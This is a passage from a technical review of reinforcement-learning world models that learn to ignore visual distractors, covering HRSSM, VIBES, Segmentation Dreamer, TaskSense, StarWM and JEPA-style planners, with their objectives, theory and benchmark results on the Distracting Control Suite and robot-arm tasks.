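2. One branch of the model infers latent states from what remains. A second branch, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first branch's, receives the complete images. Both use the first branch's memory, which keeps them from drifting apart.
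3. A latent reconstruction loss pulls the first branch's latent state towards the second's, so the model has to fill in the missing parts without redrawing any pixels.
4. A bisimulation loss similar to DBC's adjusts the distances between states from different moments.

HRSSM also keeps Dreamer's KL and reward losses.

The paper argues that neither masking nor bisimulation is enough alone, because random masking is as likely to hide the walker as the traffic, and a bisimulation loss that relies on an imperfect dynamics model may leave noise in the latent state. The paper's numerical example of the second problem doesn't work, because it uses the cosine of the angle between two states as their distance, and the cosine is largest when the states are identical. If the distance is one minus the cosine, the errors are about 0.06, well above the example's tolerance of 0.01. Zhu and colleagues had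 already given a simpler reason for the same conclusion. An encoder that keeps every detail satisfies the bisimulation rule trivially, because each image then forms its own group.

In tests with video backgrounds, masking contributed more than bisimulation. The version without masking usually had the lowest return, and on Reacher Easy it failed to learn an acceptable policy. The version without the bisimulation loss matched the full model on nearly half the tasks. This agrees with the 370-setting comparison, where metric losses added little to self-prediction. On Cartpole, however, bisimulation alone beat the full model, possibly because masking random blocks often hid the thin pole.

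HRSSM averaged 755 over six Control Suite tasks with greyscale driving videos, and 754 when the test videos came from a different category. But greyscale video is an easy test, since it barely affected plain SAC. HRSSM did poorly on the ball-in-cup task, which the paper attributes to sparse rewards.

### How VIBES does without a decoder

Dreamer's training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the recorded images and rewards. Freed and colleagues start from the same bound but remove Dreamer's "remember everything" incentive by letting each image depend directly on earlier images. They also use the true probability of each image in place of a decoder's estimate. Nobody knows this probability, but it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound and cancels. The model therefore needs no decoder, and training maximises the sum over all steps of

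ln p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − ln q(z_t | history) + ln p(r_t | z_t, a_t)

where z_t is the latent state and the history consists of all images and actions before step t. Four networks are involved:

1. The encoder combines the current image with earlier images and actions. It outputs 50 numbers, rescales them so that the vector has length one, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each.
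2. The reward model predicts the reward from the latent state and the action, which gives the third term.
3. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, which gives the first term. In practice, it also has a memory of earlier latent states and actions, as in Dreamer.
4. The adversary, q, predicts the same latent state but has access to the original images. Its success counts against the model.

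The gap between the dynamics model and the adversary shows what the encoder has wrongly discarded. Suppose the encoder maps the steady and tipping walkers from the bisimulation example to the same latent state, although only the tipping one is about to fall. If the two poses are equally likely, the dynamics model can only assign each outcome a probability of one half, while the adversary can predict the outcome from the images. The objective is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, lower than if the encoder recorded whether the walker was tipping.

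Traffic creates no such gap if the latent state contains nothing about the cars, because the cars' positions then don't help the adversary predict the next latent state. If the latent state includes a car's position but not its speed, a gap appears, and the encoder can close it by either adding the speed or removing the position.

Training alternates between updating the model with the adversary's weights frozen and updating the adversary. By the envelope theorem, a result from optimisation theory, freezing the adversary still gives the correct gradient for the model as long as the adversary is the best possible predictor. To keep the adversary close to optimal, Freed and colleagues give it three times the encoder's learning rate. On Cheetah Run, the adversary's advantage over the dynamics model shrank about fifteenfold during training but never disappeared. The policy learns from imagined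 rollouts, as in Dreamer, and the agent doesn't need the adversary after training.

### What the theorems establish

The theory centres on a quantity called the sufficiency violation:

Δ = Σ [ I(z_t ; history | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) + I(r_t ; history | z_t, a_t) ]

Here I(A ; B | C) is the information that B adds about A when C is already known. For the reward, the history also includes the current image and action. Δ is zero when the history wouldn't improve any prediction the model makes from its latent state. In the tipping-walker example, the first term is 0.69 nats.

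Freed and colleagues prove that the objective equals C − Δ − M. C doesn't depend on the model, and M measures how far the dynamics and reward models fall short of the best predictions possible from the latent state. If these two models are flexible enough, maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising Δ.

A second theorem shows that every optimal solution groups histories into a bisimulation if three conditions hold: some encoder can bring Δ to exactly zero, the dynamics and reward models can then predict perfectly, and the training data covers every history and action.

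VIBES doesn't meet these conditions, because its noise could produce any latent state from any history, though with a tiny probability. No latent state therefore identifies the history with certainty, and Δ stays above zero in any task where the reward depends on the history. Its minimum may still be very small, but Freed and colleagues can't measure Δ directly and don't derive a limit on how much a given violation could reduce the return.

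They also note that neither theorem implies that the encoder discards distractors. An encoder that preserved the whole history would have no sufficiency violation, just as keeping every image distinct satisfies the bisimulation rule. They attribute the pressure to discard distractors to the bottleneck created by the fixed noise and fixed length, which their theorems don't cover.

### How tight the bottleneck is

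Without the rescaling, the encoder could make the noise negligible by outputting very large numbers. With the length fixed at one, the latent state can carry at most 25 ln 201, or about 133 nats per frame, by the standard formula for a noisy channel. Identifying one of 88 rooms takes only ln 88, or about 4.5 nats, so this limit alone doesn't prevent the latent state from also encoding the scenery.

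However, the vector has a fixed length, so describing the room leaves less of it for describing the robot arm. If the room takes up half of the squared length, the part that describes the arm shrinks to 71% of the vector's length, and the noise blurs it more.

The noise also adds a small penalty for storing any detail. Suppose one component of the latent state records a room that stays the same for fifty frames. The adversary can identify the room exactly from the images, while the dynamics model has only noisy copies from earlier latent states. Even if the dynamics model averages these copies perfectly, its disadvantage adds up to ½ ln 50, or about 2 nats. Storing a background bit for fifty frames saved Dreamer about 656 nats in the worked example, but in VIBES, storing the room has no benefit to offset the 2-nat penalty. Storing the target in Reacher carries the same penalty but improves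 the reward predictions.

This is still weak pressure, since the training code multiplies the dynamics and adversary terms by 0.01 and the reward term by 1. A background that changes at random doesn't even incur the 2 nats, because the history doesn't help the adversary predict it. Only experiments can show how much of the distractor VIBES removes.

### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues used the suite's easy settings with moving backgrounds, colours and cameras all at once. The agents trained with four background videos, and the tests used four others. The table gives average returns after 500,000 steps, over five training runs per task:

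| | Mean | Ball in Cup | Cartpole | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin | Reacher Easy | Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| VIBES architecture with reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3-12M | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |

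VIBES scored significantly higher on average than every other method, including HRSSM (p = 0.022). Most of its advantage over HRSSM came from the ball-in-cup and Reacher tasks. DBC, the older bisimulation method, averaged only 68.

The two ablations split the 424-point gap between DreamerV3 and VIBES into three steps. The first switches from DreamerV3's architecture to VIBES's but keeps a decoder, the second removes the image loss, and the third adds the adversary. Apart from the image loss, the reconstruction version and "VIBES without the adversary" have the same kinds of loss, because the encoder's fixed noise reduces Dreamer's KL loss to the dynamics model's prediction error plus a constant.

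| Change in return | Mean | Ball in Cup | Cartpole | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin | Reacher Easy | Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture, with decoder | +140 | +41 | +204 | +160 | +314 | +28 | +92 |
| Remove the image loss | +189 | +449 | +115 | −33 | +122 | +565 | −83 |
| Add the adversary | +95 | +251 | +38 | +53 | +201 | +5 | +18 |

Removing the image loss accounts for about 45% of the total, the architecture for a third and the adversary for the remaining 22%. These shares depend on the order of the steps, since nobody tested the adversary with a decoder. The 45% also includes the effect of every other difference between the two programs, such as how the policy learns.

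Almost 90% of the gain from removing the image loss comes from the ball-in-cup task and Reacher, where success depends on a small ball or target. This matches the worked example for Dreamer, in which a ten-pixel ball had hardly any weight in the image loss.

Removing the decoder helped here, although DreamerV3 did far worse without its decoder, even on clean images. The version without the adversary combines reward prediction, self-prediction and a rescaled latent state. It did about as well as HRSSM, which adds masking and a distance between states. It is also much like DeepMDP with layer normalisation, which did well in the 370-setting comparison. *Bridging State and History Representations* argues that many apparently different methods for learning states rest on self-prediction. The VIBES experiments don't include the Control Suite with clean backgrounds, so they don't show whether removing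 the decoder would also help there.

About 80% of the adversary's contribution comes from the ball-in-cup task and Finger Spin. Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary matters least when the task state is deterministic and fully visible. The adversary's best possible prediction error is then constant, so leaving it out doesn't change the optimal solution.

The adversary could make a difference when something briefly hides the ball. The ball's reappearance is hard to predict, so self-prediction alone favors an encoder that leaves the ball out. With the adversary, the loss penalizes a prediction error only if the model could have avoided it using the history. No experiment tested this explanation by deliberately hiding the ball.

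Until the agent first catches the ball, VIBES's objective, like other reward-based losses, permits the latent state to collapse, because a constant state leaves the adversary no advantage. The agent still got past this stage, reaching a return of 844, but the catch task may not be sparse enough to be a hard test.

### Reacher and Walker

On Reacher Easy, both versions of VIBES scored at least 925, while the next-best method, HRSSM, scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods neglect the target because they focus on what the agent's actions affect. VIBES has to store the target because the reward depends on it. The adversary didn't matter here, so the high scores came from reward prediction and self-prediction without an image loss.

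On Walker Walk, the reconstruction version averaged 639 and VIBES averaged 574, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). Two methods, CURL (678) and CoRe (744), did significantly better than VIBES. CoRe is a recurrent model that uses a contrastive loss to match predicted latent states to real ones. Reconstruction was also competitive on Cheetah Run, scoring 469 against 489 for VIBES. Freed and colleagues do not establish when reconstruction remains competitive.

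Reconstruction may have stayed competitive on the walker and cheetah tasks because the floor hides part of the video. Stone and colleagues kept the floor opaque for these two tasks, made it partly transparent for three others, and made it completely transparent for Reacher. But the walker and cheetah tasks also have large bodies and no small target, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Repeating Walker Walk with a transparent floor would help distinguish them.

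### Robot arms in front of real rooms

The robot tasks set in real rooms come from Realistic ManiSkill, which Zhu and colleagues created with about 90 scanned indoor scenes. Returns here are not on the Control Suite's scale. Freed and colleagues list the following results, with the last four rows taken from the HRSSM paper:

| | Learned parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
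| DreamerV3-12M | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3-1M | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 | 278 |
| TIA | 13.8 | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDP | 7.5 | 155 | 71 |
| RePo | 1.7 | 83 | 92 |

DreamerV3-12M had the higher average on both tasks, but neither difference from VIBES was significant (p = 0.25 and p = 0.11). With six training runs each, this doesn't show that the two are equally good. DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters and twice as much experience. Each model received about 100,000 training updates, which corresponded to 100,000 environment steps for VIBES and 203,000 for DreamerV3.

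More than half of VIBES's parameters belong to the adversary, so the trained agent needs only about 1.4 million. The adversary seems to make learning more reliable on Turn Faucet, where two of the six runs without it never learned the task. On Lift Cube, it made no significant difference.

The older results in the table deserve little weight. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* reported a return of 138 for DreamerV3 on Turn Faucet, using unofficial code and a model with 18.2 million parameters. The official code reached 851 with a smaller model, though possibly with more experience. RePo's scores of 83 and 92 also conflict with the original paper, in which Zhu and colleagues described its performance on these tasks as "saturating".

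These discrepancies affect other comparisons too. Sun and colleagues left DreamerV3 out of their tests of MInCo because HRSSM had already outperformed it. HRSSM did average 599 to DreamerV3's 277 on the Distracting Control Suite, but DreamerV3-12M is far ahead in the later robot-arm results.

### Robust return without removal

Freed and colleagues ran their nearest-neighbour test on both robot tasks, with similar results. The table gives the share of closest latent states that showed the same room as the original frame:

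| Neighbours in the same room | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3-12M | 40.9% | 41.0% |
| VIBES | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DreamerV3's figures are even more striking than they look, because a score of 100% was not achievable. Each run used 50 episodes and a pool of 88 rooms. If the simulator draws each room independently and with equal probability, the chance that at least one of the other 49 episodes takes place in the same room is 1 − (87/88)⁴⁹, so the highest score to expect is about 43%. DreamerV3 came close to this. When another episode took place in the same room, the nearest neighbours of DreamerV3's latent states almost always came from that room. VIBES reached about a fifth of the maximum on Lift Cube and an eighth on Turn Faucet.

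On both tasks, then, DreamerV3-12M's return is robust even though the model removes hardly any of the scenery from its latent state. Removing more of the scenery may have let VIBES use a smaller model, but the experiments don't isolate this effect because they didn't include a 3-million-parameter DreamerV3 or a 10-million-parameter VIBES.

VIBES's neighbours still shared a room five to seven times as often as they would by chance. A trained probe might recover the room even from latent states that scored 1.1%, but Freed and colleagues don't report one.

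Storing the scenery did little harm partly because each room stayed still, so it added to Dreamer's KL loss only when it first appeared. The test rooms also came from the same pool as the training rooms, so DreamerV3's encoder was never tested on unfamiliar scenery. On the Distracting Control Suite, where the video, colours and camera all moved and the test videos were new, the same DreamerV3 configuration scored 277 and VIBES scored 701. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, but this contrast suggests that whether an agent can keep its return high without removing distractors from its latent state depends on the type of distractor.

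### A latent state for one reward

Freed and colleagues also examined latent states on Reacher Easy by rendering each of ten recorded arm movements with ten background videos. In a two-dimensional map of the latent states, the points shifted clearly with the arm's movement but barely with the video.

The nearest neighbours also showed that VIBES placed images close together when the arm and the target had the same positions relative to each other, even if the whole arrangement had rotated about the centre. Bisimulation allows the encoder to merge these images because the best actions are the same for each. This is a useful simplification for the original task, but it would count as an error under Luo and colleagues' definition of perfect denoising, which requires different task states to stay distinct.

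The encoder may discard the arm's absolute angle along with the background, which would become a problem if the task changed. If the arm had to point straight up instead of touching the target, the reward would depend on that angle, and the encoder would have to learn again from images. Dreamer's reconstruction loss keeps the angle because the decoder needs it to draw the arm.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in RePo and suggest training one model to predict the rewards of several tasks at once. The latent state would then keep what any of those tasks required. This would help with the pointing task only if the designer had included that task, or another that depends on the arm's angle, before training.

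## StarWM and related models: reconstructing only selected parts of the image

Dreamer's image loss makes the latent state store the background, but it also provides most of the information about the agent. VIBES and the other decoder-free models drop this loss entirely. Another option is to apply it only to the parts of the image that matter for the task. If the loss in the worked example for Dreamer covered only the walker's pixels, storing the background bit would not reduce the loss, while storing the limb bit would still reduce it by 2.4 nats per frame.

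Something then has to determine which pixels those are. Four systems built on DreamerV3 do this in different ways:

| System | What selects the region | What the encoder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation Dreamer | A mask of the objects the designer considers relevant | The whole image |
| Policy-Shaped Prediction | How strongly each object's pixels affect the policy's action | The whole image |
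| TaskSense | Attention trained to help predict actions | The attended part of the image |
| StarWM | Attention trained on action prediction and on consistency over time | The whole image, but only attended features enter the latent state |

### A mask chosen by the designer

Segmentation Dreamer, from Kim and colleagues, trains the decoder to reconstruct a masked version of the image. The designer lists the relevant objects, and the mask blacks out everything else. The encoder still receives the original image, so the agent needs no mask after training.

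A simulator can supply exact masks. Outside simulators, a pretrained segmentation model can estimate them after adapting to one to ten labelled examples. The segmentation model sometimes misses a leg, and the image loss would then train the latent state to leave out the leg too. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second decoder, which predicts the mask from the latent state. Training skips the image loss for any pixel that this decoder marks as relevant but the segmentation model doesn't. With driving videos in the background and one labelled example per task, the average return over six Control Suite tasks was 674 with this correction and 563 without it. When Kim and colleagues used the second decoder to train the latent state as well as to check the masks, the average fell to 366.

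With exact masks, Segmentation Dreamer did about as well on most tasks as DreamerV3 did without distractors. DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks when the distractor videos were present. Segmentation Dreamer also learned a sparse-reward version of Cartpole Swingup that TIA, RePo, DreamerPro and TD-MPC2 failed to learn. Its mask is available from the start because it doesn't depend on reward.

The designer can still choose the wrong objects. On Cheetah Run, Kim and colleagues at first included only the cheetah's body in the mask, and the return stayed below that of DreamerV3 without distractors. Adding the ground, which the legs push against, sped up learning and closed most of the gap.

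Kim and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to follow a marked lane, using a simulator that randomised colours, lighting and scenery and a mask that kept only the lane. On a real track, the robot averaged a return of 106, compared with −120 for DreamerV3 and 4 for a larger DreamerV3. Lane markings are easy to specify in advance, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to do this for the obstacles a self-driving car might meet. They also acknowledge that a segmentation model may confuse a relevant object with a similar-looking distractor.

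### Weighting pixels by their effect on the policy

*Policy-shaped prediction* derives the region from the policy instead. The method computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the policy's action. These values are noisy, so the training code averages them within each object that a segmentation model outlines, and then rescales them to average 1 over the image. If W is the result for a pixel, the image loss at that pixel has the weight

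0.9 W + 0.1

The constant 0.1 matters most at the start of training. An untrained policy reacts to pixels nearly at random, so a world model trained to follow those reactions would learn to reconstruct arbitrary objects. The policy would then have to learn from that model. Without the constant, returns rose more slowly at first.

The constant also keeps the background in the loss, so the method gives the background lower priority but doesn't aim to remove it completely. Suppose the walker covers a tenth of the image and only its pixels affect the policy. W is then 10 on the walker and 0 elsewhere, so the weights are 9.1 and 0.1. In the worked example, storing the limb bit now saves about 22 nats per frame, and storing the background bit saves 1.3. A model short of capacity would store the limb bit first, but storing the background bit still saves more than the 0.69 nats it can add to the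 KL loss.

The researchers tested Policy-Shaped Prediction with a distractor designed to use up the world model's capacity. The background was one of 2,500 grids of coloured squares, determined by the elapsed time and the agent's previous action, so it was perfectly predictable but useless for the task. On Cheetah Run, DreamerV3 reconstructed the grids accurately, but the cheetah became blurred or disappeared. The average returns were 383 for Policy-Shaped Prediction, 200 for TIA, 158 for DreamerV3 and 7 for the Denoised MDP, whose latent variable y can't represent a background that responds to actions. DrQ-v2, an agent without a world model, reached 565.

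DreamerV3 learned the task well when the same grids appeared in random order, so the problem was clutter that the model could learn to predict, rather than clutter alone.

The pixel weights explain only part of the improvement. The method also trains an adversary that removes information about the previous action from the encoder's output. The adversary alone raised the return from 158 to 324, perhaps because the grids reveal the previous action, so the adversary penalized encoding them. Pixel weighting alone reached 231. Each figure comes from three training runs. On Hopper Stand, a harder task, only one of the three runs of the full method learned anything.

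### Attention that predicts actions

*TaskSense* trains its attention to help predict actions. The coloured grids would be a difficult test for it because, unlike ordinary video, they reveal part of the action.

TaskSense computes its mask before encoding the image. A small network takes the previous latent state and outputs a probability for each cell of an 8 by 8 grid. During training, the model samples a mask from these probabilities and multiplies the image by it. The encoder receives only the masked image and the mask, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct only the masked image.

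An empty mask would make this reconstruction trivial, and a further loss penalises large masks. Inverse dynamics keeps the mask from becoming empty, because the model has to predict the action from the change in the encoder's output between two frames, which is impossible if the mask hides everything. On Cheetah Run, the attention covered the legs and left out even the torso.

With randomly chosen video frames in the background, TaskSense had an average return of 490 over six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. The gains came from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Both models nearly solved Walker Stand and failed on Cartpole Swingup and Hopper Hop. On clean backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 777. The paper describes this as matching DreamerV3, but on Walker Run TaskSense's return was 474 and DreamerV3's was 724, so the mask probably hid something useful in that task.

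Restricting the image loss seems to have mattered less than some of the other changes. In the paper's ablations, making the decoder reconstruct the full image reduced returns less than removing the action-prediction loss or making the mask deterministic. An encoder that receives little of the background can't store much of it, even if the decoder has to reconstruct the full image.

### StarWM's two streams

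StarWM, from Zhang and colleagues, also uses attention, but it applies the attention inside the encoder and gives the rest of the scene a separate route to the decoder:

1. The first layers of the encoder turn the image into an 8 by 8 grid of feature vectors.
2. Four learned queries each distribute a total weight of one over the 64 cells. For each query, the model computes the weighted average of the features and of the cells' coordinates. These averages form the dynamics stream, the only image information that enters the recurrent model.
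3. A residual stream compresses the encoder's full output into 128 numbers, which the model uses for reconstruction and nothing else.
4. The decoder computes one grid of features from the latent state, F_dyn, and another from the residual stream, F_res. It combines them as

F = M · F_dyn + (1 − M) · F_res

where M is the total attention on a cell, capped at 1. Further layers turn F into an image.

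TIA combines two reconstructions with a similar formula, but its image loss helps determine the mask. StarWM trains its attention with two other losses, neither of which requires reward.

The inverse-dynamics loss trains a network to predict the action from the attended features of two successive frames. The loss draws attention to regions whose changes reveal the action, such as the walker's legs.

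The contrastive loss compares the attended features of one frame with those of the next frame and with those of a frame picked at random from the training batch:

−ln σ(u_t · u_{t+1} / τ) − ln σ(−u_t · ũ / τ)

Here u_t and u_{t+1} are vectors computed from the two successive frames, ũ is the vector computed from the random frame, and τ is 0.1. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when successive frames give similar vectors and the random frame gives a different one. Since the random frame usually comes from another episode, the loss favours encoding anything that stays the same within an episode and differs between episodes.

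### Keeping the image loss away from the attention

The attention weights affect how well the decoder can reconstruct the image, so the image loss could also train them, which would favour attention to whatever takes up the most pixels. StarWM prevents this with stop-gradients, which make the recurrent model and the decoder treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. The image loss can still change what the latent state records about an attended leg, but it can't shift attention from the leg to the traffic.

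Zhang and colleagues tested two alternatives with random-frame video backgrounds. The last column gives the largest weight that one query placed on a single cell, where perfectly even attention would give 0.016:

| | Walker Walk return | Cheetah Run return | Largest weight, Cheetah Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarWM | 873 | 466 | 0.94 |
| All losses train the attention | 181 | 182 | 0.02 |
| Only the recurrent model's losses train it | 135 | 199 | 0.52 |

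When gradients from the image loss could reach the attention, the attention weights spread almost evenly over the image, and the agent did about as badly as it did without useful guidance. But on a clean background, the version in the bottom row scored 881 on Cheetah Run and StarWM scored only 752, so the guidance can lower the score when there is nothing to filter out.

Even with the stop-gradients, the latent state may contain background information. The image loss still trains the encoder, and each cell corresponds to a patch of 64 pixels, so a cell that covers a foot also covers some of the scenery around it. A direct test of the latent state is needed to measure how much of that scenery it encodes.

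### Probing the latent state

For this purpose, Zhang and colleagues built a small environment called NoisyShape. Each image shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon. Two of the agent's four actions change the object's colour, and the other two change its size and, at the end of each size cycle, its shape. At every step, the object jumps to a random position in front of a random video frame. Rewards are random noise, so they can't guide the model. The relevant information here is whatever the actions change.

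After training, the researchers froze each world model and trained probes to recover the object's properties from the latent state. They probed latent states computed from a real image and latent states after fifteen steps of imagination, during which the model receives actions but no images. Probes can succeed on the first kind and fail on the second if the dynamics model can't preserve the information.

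| | Colour | Shape | Size | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At encoding** | | | | |
| DreamerV3 | 99.9% | 69.4% | 98.9% | 0.006 |
| R2-Dreamer | 99.4% | 37.9% | 74.5% | 0.028 |
| StarWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.066 |
| **After 15 imagined steps** | | | | |
| DreamerV3 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 87.5% | – |
| R2-Dreamer | 71.4% | 25.4% | 33.3% | – |
| StarWM | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | – |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33.3% | 0.071 |

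The position error is the average squared distance between the true and predicted positions, in units of the image width. Always guessing the centre gives an error of 0.071. DreamerV3's latent state therefore accounted for about 92% of the variation in position, which is useless for predicting anything, yet the probe could identify the shape only 69% of the time. After fifteen steps, the probe's accuracy on shape was close to chance. StarWM kept the shape almost perfectly and dropped about 93% of the variation in position.

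StarWM's latent state describes the object but can leave out its position, because the decoder gets the position from the attention weights for the current frame. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by combining parts of two images. Swapping the residual stream changed the background, swapping the dynamics stream changed the object, and swapping the attention weights moved the object.

Adding only the two-stream decoder to DreamerV3, without the attention, also removed the random position from the latent state, but accuracy on shape fell to 40% at encoding and accuracy on size to 52%. This model lost relevant information along with the irrelevant, so probing only for the distractor would have made it look successful.

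A model that could never represent position would also pass the position test, so the researchers ran a version in which the object moves in a straight line and bounces off the edges. In this version, StarWM stored the position, with an error of 0.0008 at encoding and 0.015 after fifteen imagined steps, compared with 0.135 for chance. The researchers also trained a probe to identify which of twenty background frames was showing. The probe was correct 82.4% of the time with DreamerV3's latent state and 5.0% with StarWM's, which is chance.

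This is the most direct evidence of a successful partition among the systems described so far. The background is still in the residual stream, but a trained probe couldn't detect it in the latent state that a policy would use. However, the background frames changed at random in this test, so the result doesn't show whether an ordered video would also stay out of that latent state.

### Ordered video and random frames

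Zhang and colleagues then compared returns on six Control Suite tasks. Each episode used one clip from a set of 100 and removed the floor, so the video filled the entire background. In the sequential setting the clip played in order. In the random setting, every step showed a random frame from the episode's clip. One variant of StarWM, called StarWM-R, also trains the attention to help predict reward. The table gives average returns over the six tasks, with three training runs per task:

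| | Sequential video | Random frames |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | 96 | 109 |
| Iso-Dream++ | 55 | 105 |
| R2-Dreamer | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | 538 | 542 |

Agents trained for three million steps with sequential video but only one million with random frames, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Even with a third of the training, DreamerV3 did better with random frames, as it did with the coloured grids.

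With sequential video, R2-Dreamer beat StarWM on all six tasks except Cheetah Run. With random frames, StarWM beat every earlier method on all tasks except ball-in-cup. R2-Dreamer's return on Walker Walk was 936 with sequential video and 158 with random frames.

R2-Dreamer's loss trains the latent state to match the encoder's output, including the part that describes the video. When the video's frames play in order, the latent state can match that part without much KL loss. Random frames change the output unpredictably at every step, and a latent state that encodes them has less capacity for information about the agent. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that ordered backgrounds fit the redundancy-reduction loss well. If this is right, R2-Dreamer may achieve its high return with sequential video without removing the video from its latent state. They didn't probe the latent state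 for the video, so we can't tell from the returns alone whether it is still there.

For StarWM, the difference comes from the contrastive loss. With random frames, the agent's body is the main thing that stays similar from one frame to the next, so both attention losses favour it, though the general look of a room might also persist because the frames all come from one clip. With sequential video, recognising the clip is enough to keep the contrastive loss low, because the random comparison frame usually shows a different clip. Removing this loss lowered returns substantially with random frames but raised them slightly with sequential video.

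The effect is clearest in Cartpole Swingup with sequential video. StarWM's attention drifted to the two ends of the track and its return was 309, while StarWM-R's attention focused on the cart and pole and its return was 771. Across all six tasks with sequential video, a randomly chosen run of StarWM-R beat one of R2-Dreamer 46% of the time, so the two models performed similarly.

The DreamerV3 figures come from an unofficial version of the code. Without distractors, this version scored 555 on Finger Spin, compared with 886 in the original paper, so the comparison may understate DreamerV3's performance somewhat. The use of unofficial code is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 165 against 437.

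### Small objects and delayed effects

StarWM's attention uses a coarse 8 by 8 grid. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the walker to half its usual height and width, StarWM's return on Walker Walk with random frames fell from about 850 to 350. The other methods' returns also fell, and StarWM's was still the highest. A finer grid might help but would need more computation.

The inverse-dynamics loss also relies on an action having a visible effect by the next frame. In a version of NoisyShape where each effect appeared one step late, attention on the object fell from 85% to 44%, and the probe's accuracy on shape fell from 99.9% to 38.5%. Comparing frames one step later restored the accuracy to 99.8%, but this requires the designer to know the delay.

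### Relevant objects that the agent doesn't control

Like AC-State's loss, StarWM's inverse-dynamics loss does not reward the model for encoding the target in Reacher, so whether StarWM encodes it depends on the contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues measured what information is lost in Reacher, ball-in-cup and a version of NoisyShape with a second object that stays still throughout each episode. For the still object, the table shows how much of the variation in its position a probe could explain, and the other rows show returns.

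| Relevant content | Background | StarWM | StarWM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a still object | Random frames | 0.80 | – |
| | Sequential video | 0.13 | – |
| Target in Reacher | Random frames | 690 | 657 |
| | Sequential video | 391 | 789 |
| Ball in the ball-in-cup task | Random frames | 98 | 303 |
| | Sequential video | 114 | 304 |

The target in Reacher stays in one place during an episode and moves between episodes, and the contrastive loss favours features that behave this way. With random frames in the background, StarWM keeps the target and reaches a return of 690. An ordered background video identifies the episode just as well, so attending to the target no longer reduces the loss by much, and the return falls to 391. Training the attention on reward as well raises it to 789, because the reward depends on where the target is.

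The still object in NoisyShape follows the same pattern, except that the probe could recover its colour with either background. StarWM lost the object's position when the background was sequential video, which would be a more serious loss than colour if the object were a target.

The ball moves during the episode, so the contrastive loss doesn't favour it with either background. It also moves only because the cup pulls on it, and a single action explains little of its motion, so StarWM scores about 100 with both backgrounds. Reward-guided attention raises the return to 304, still far below the 948 that StarWM reaches on this task without distractors. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it recovers all the failures in this comparison is therefore too strong for this task. The ball may be too small for the grid, or rewards may be too rare early in training to guide the attention.

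On Reacher, selecting parts of the image can also be worse than storing all of it. With sequential video, StarWM-R scored 789, below DreamerV3's 881 and R2-Dreamer's 947. With random frames, however, DreamerV3 fell to 450 and R2-Dreamer to 66.

The same gap could matter for robots that handle objects, because a robot that has to pick up a particular object needs to know where it is before anything moves it. Zhang and colleagues trained StarWM on recordings of a simulated robot arm at a table with blocks and measured where its attention went in frames where a block was moving. The gripper tip's share of the attention was 8.7 times its share of the image, and the moving block's was 6.1 times. For blocks that weren't moving, the ratio was 1.5, below the 2.0 obtained by pairing each attention map with the wrong frame.

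### Why observations can't settle what matters

Zhang and colleagues argue that these failures aren't specific to their contrastive loss, because images and actions alone aren't enough to determine whether something predictable that the agent can't control matters for the task.

Two walkers could train in front of the same traffic video, with one rewarded for walking forward and the other for staying level with a red car. If both begin with random actions, their recordings contain the same kinds of images and actions, and only the rewards differ. An objective that ignores reward therefore trains the same latent state for both. If that state includes the red car, it stores a distractor for the first walker, but if it leaves the car out, the second walker can't learn its task.

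The designer therefore chooses the weight on the contrastive loss by assuming whether predictable things tend to matter. The weight should be high if the walker has to follow the car and low if it only has to walk, so the right setting can't be determined from video alone, however much there is.

Storing everything predictable is safer when the model has enough capacity, which may be why DreamerV3 did well on Reacher with sequential video. Its low returns on the other tasks with sequential video show that this approach can also hurt performance badly.

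Reward can supply the missing information, as it does in StarWM-R, but only after the agent has received some. In Segmentation Dreamer, the mask for Reacher includes the target even if the agent has never reached it, as long as the segmentation model can find such a small object. The model often failed to do so with only one labelled example.

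## LeWorldModel and CF-JEPA: distractors in joint-embedding world models

StarWM needed reward to keep information about the target in Reacher when an ordered video played behind the arm. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains without reward or a decoder, learning by self-prediction from recorded images and actions. The resulting model can be used for any task whose goal can be shown in an image, but nothing in training indicates which parts of the scene those tasks will involve.

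### Planning towards a picture

The JEPA world models described here plan by model-predictive control, as TD-MPC2 does, but they score each action sequence by comparing its predicted outcome with an image of the goal. The encoder converts the image into a latent state g, and the dynamics model predicts the latent state x that the sequence would lead to. In the simplest version, the score is the squared distance ‖x − g‖², where lower is better.

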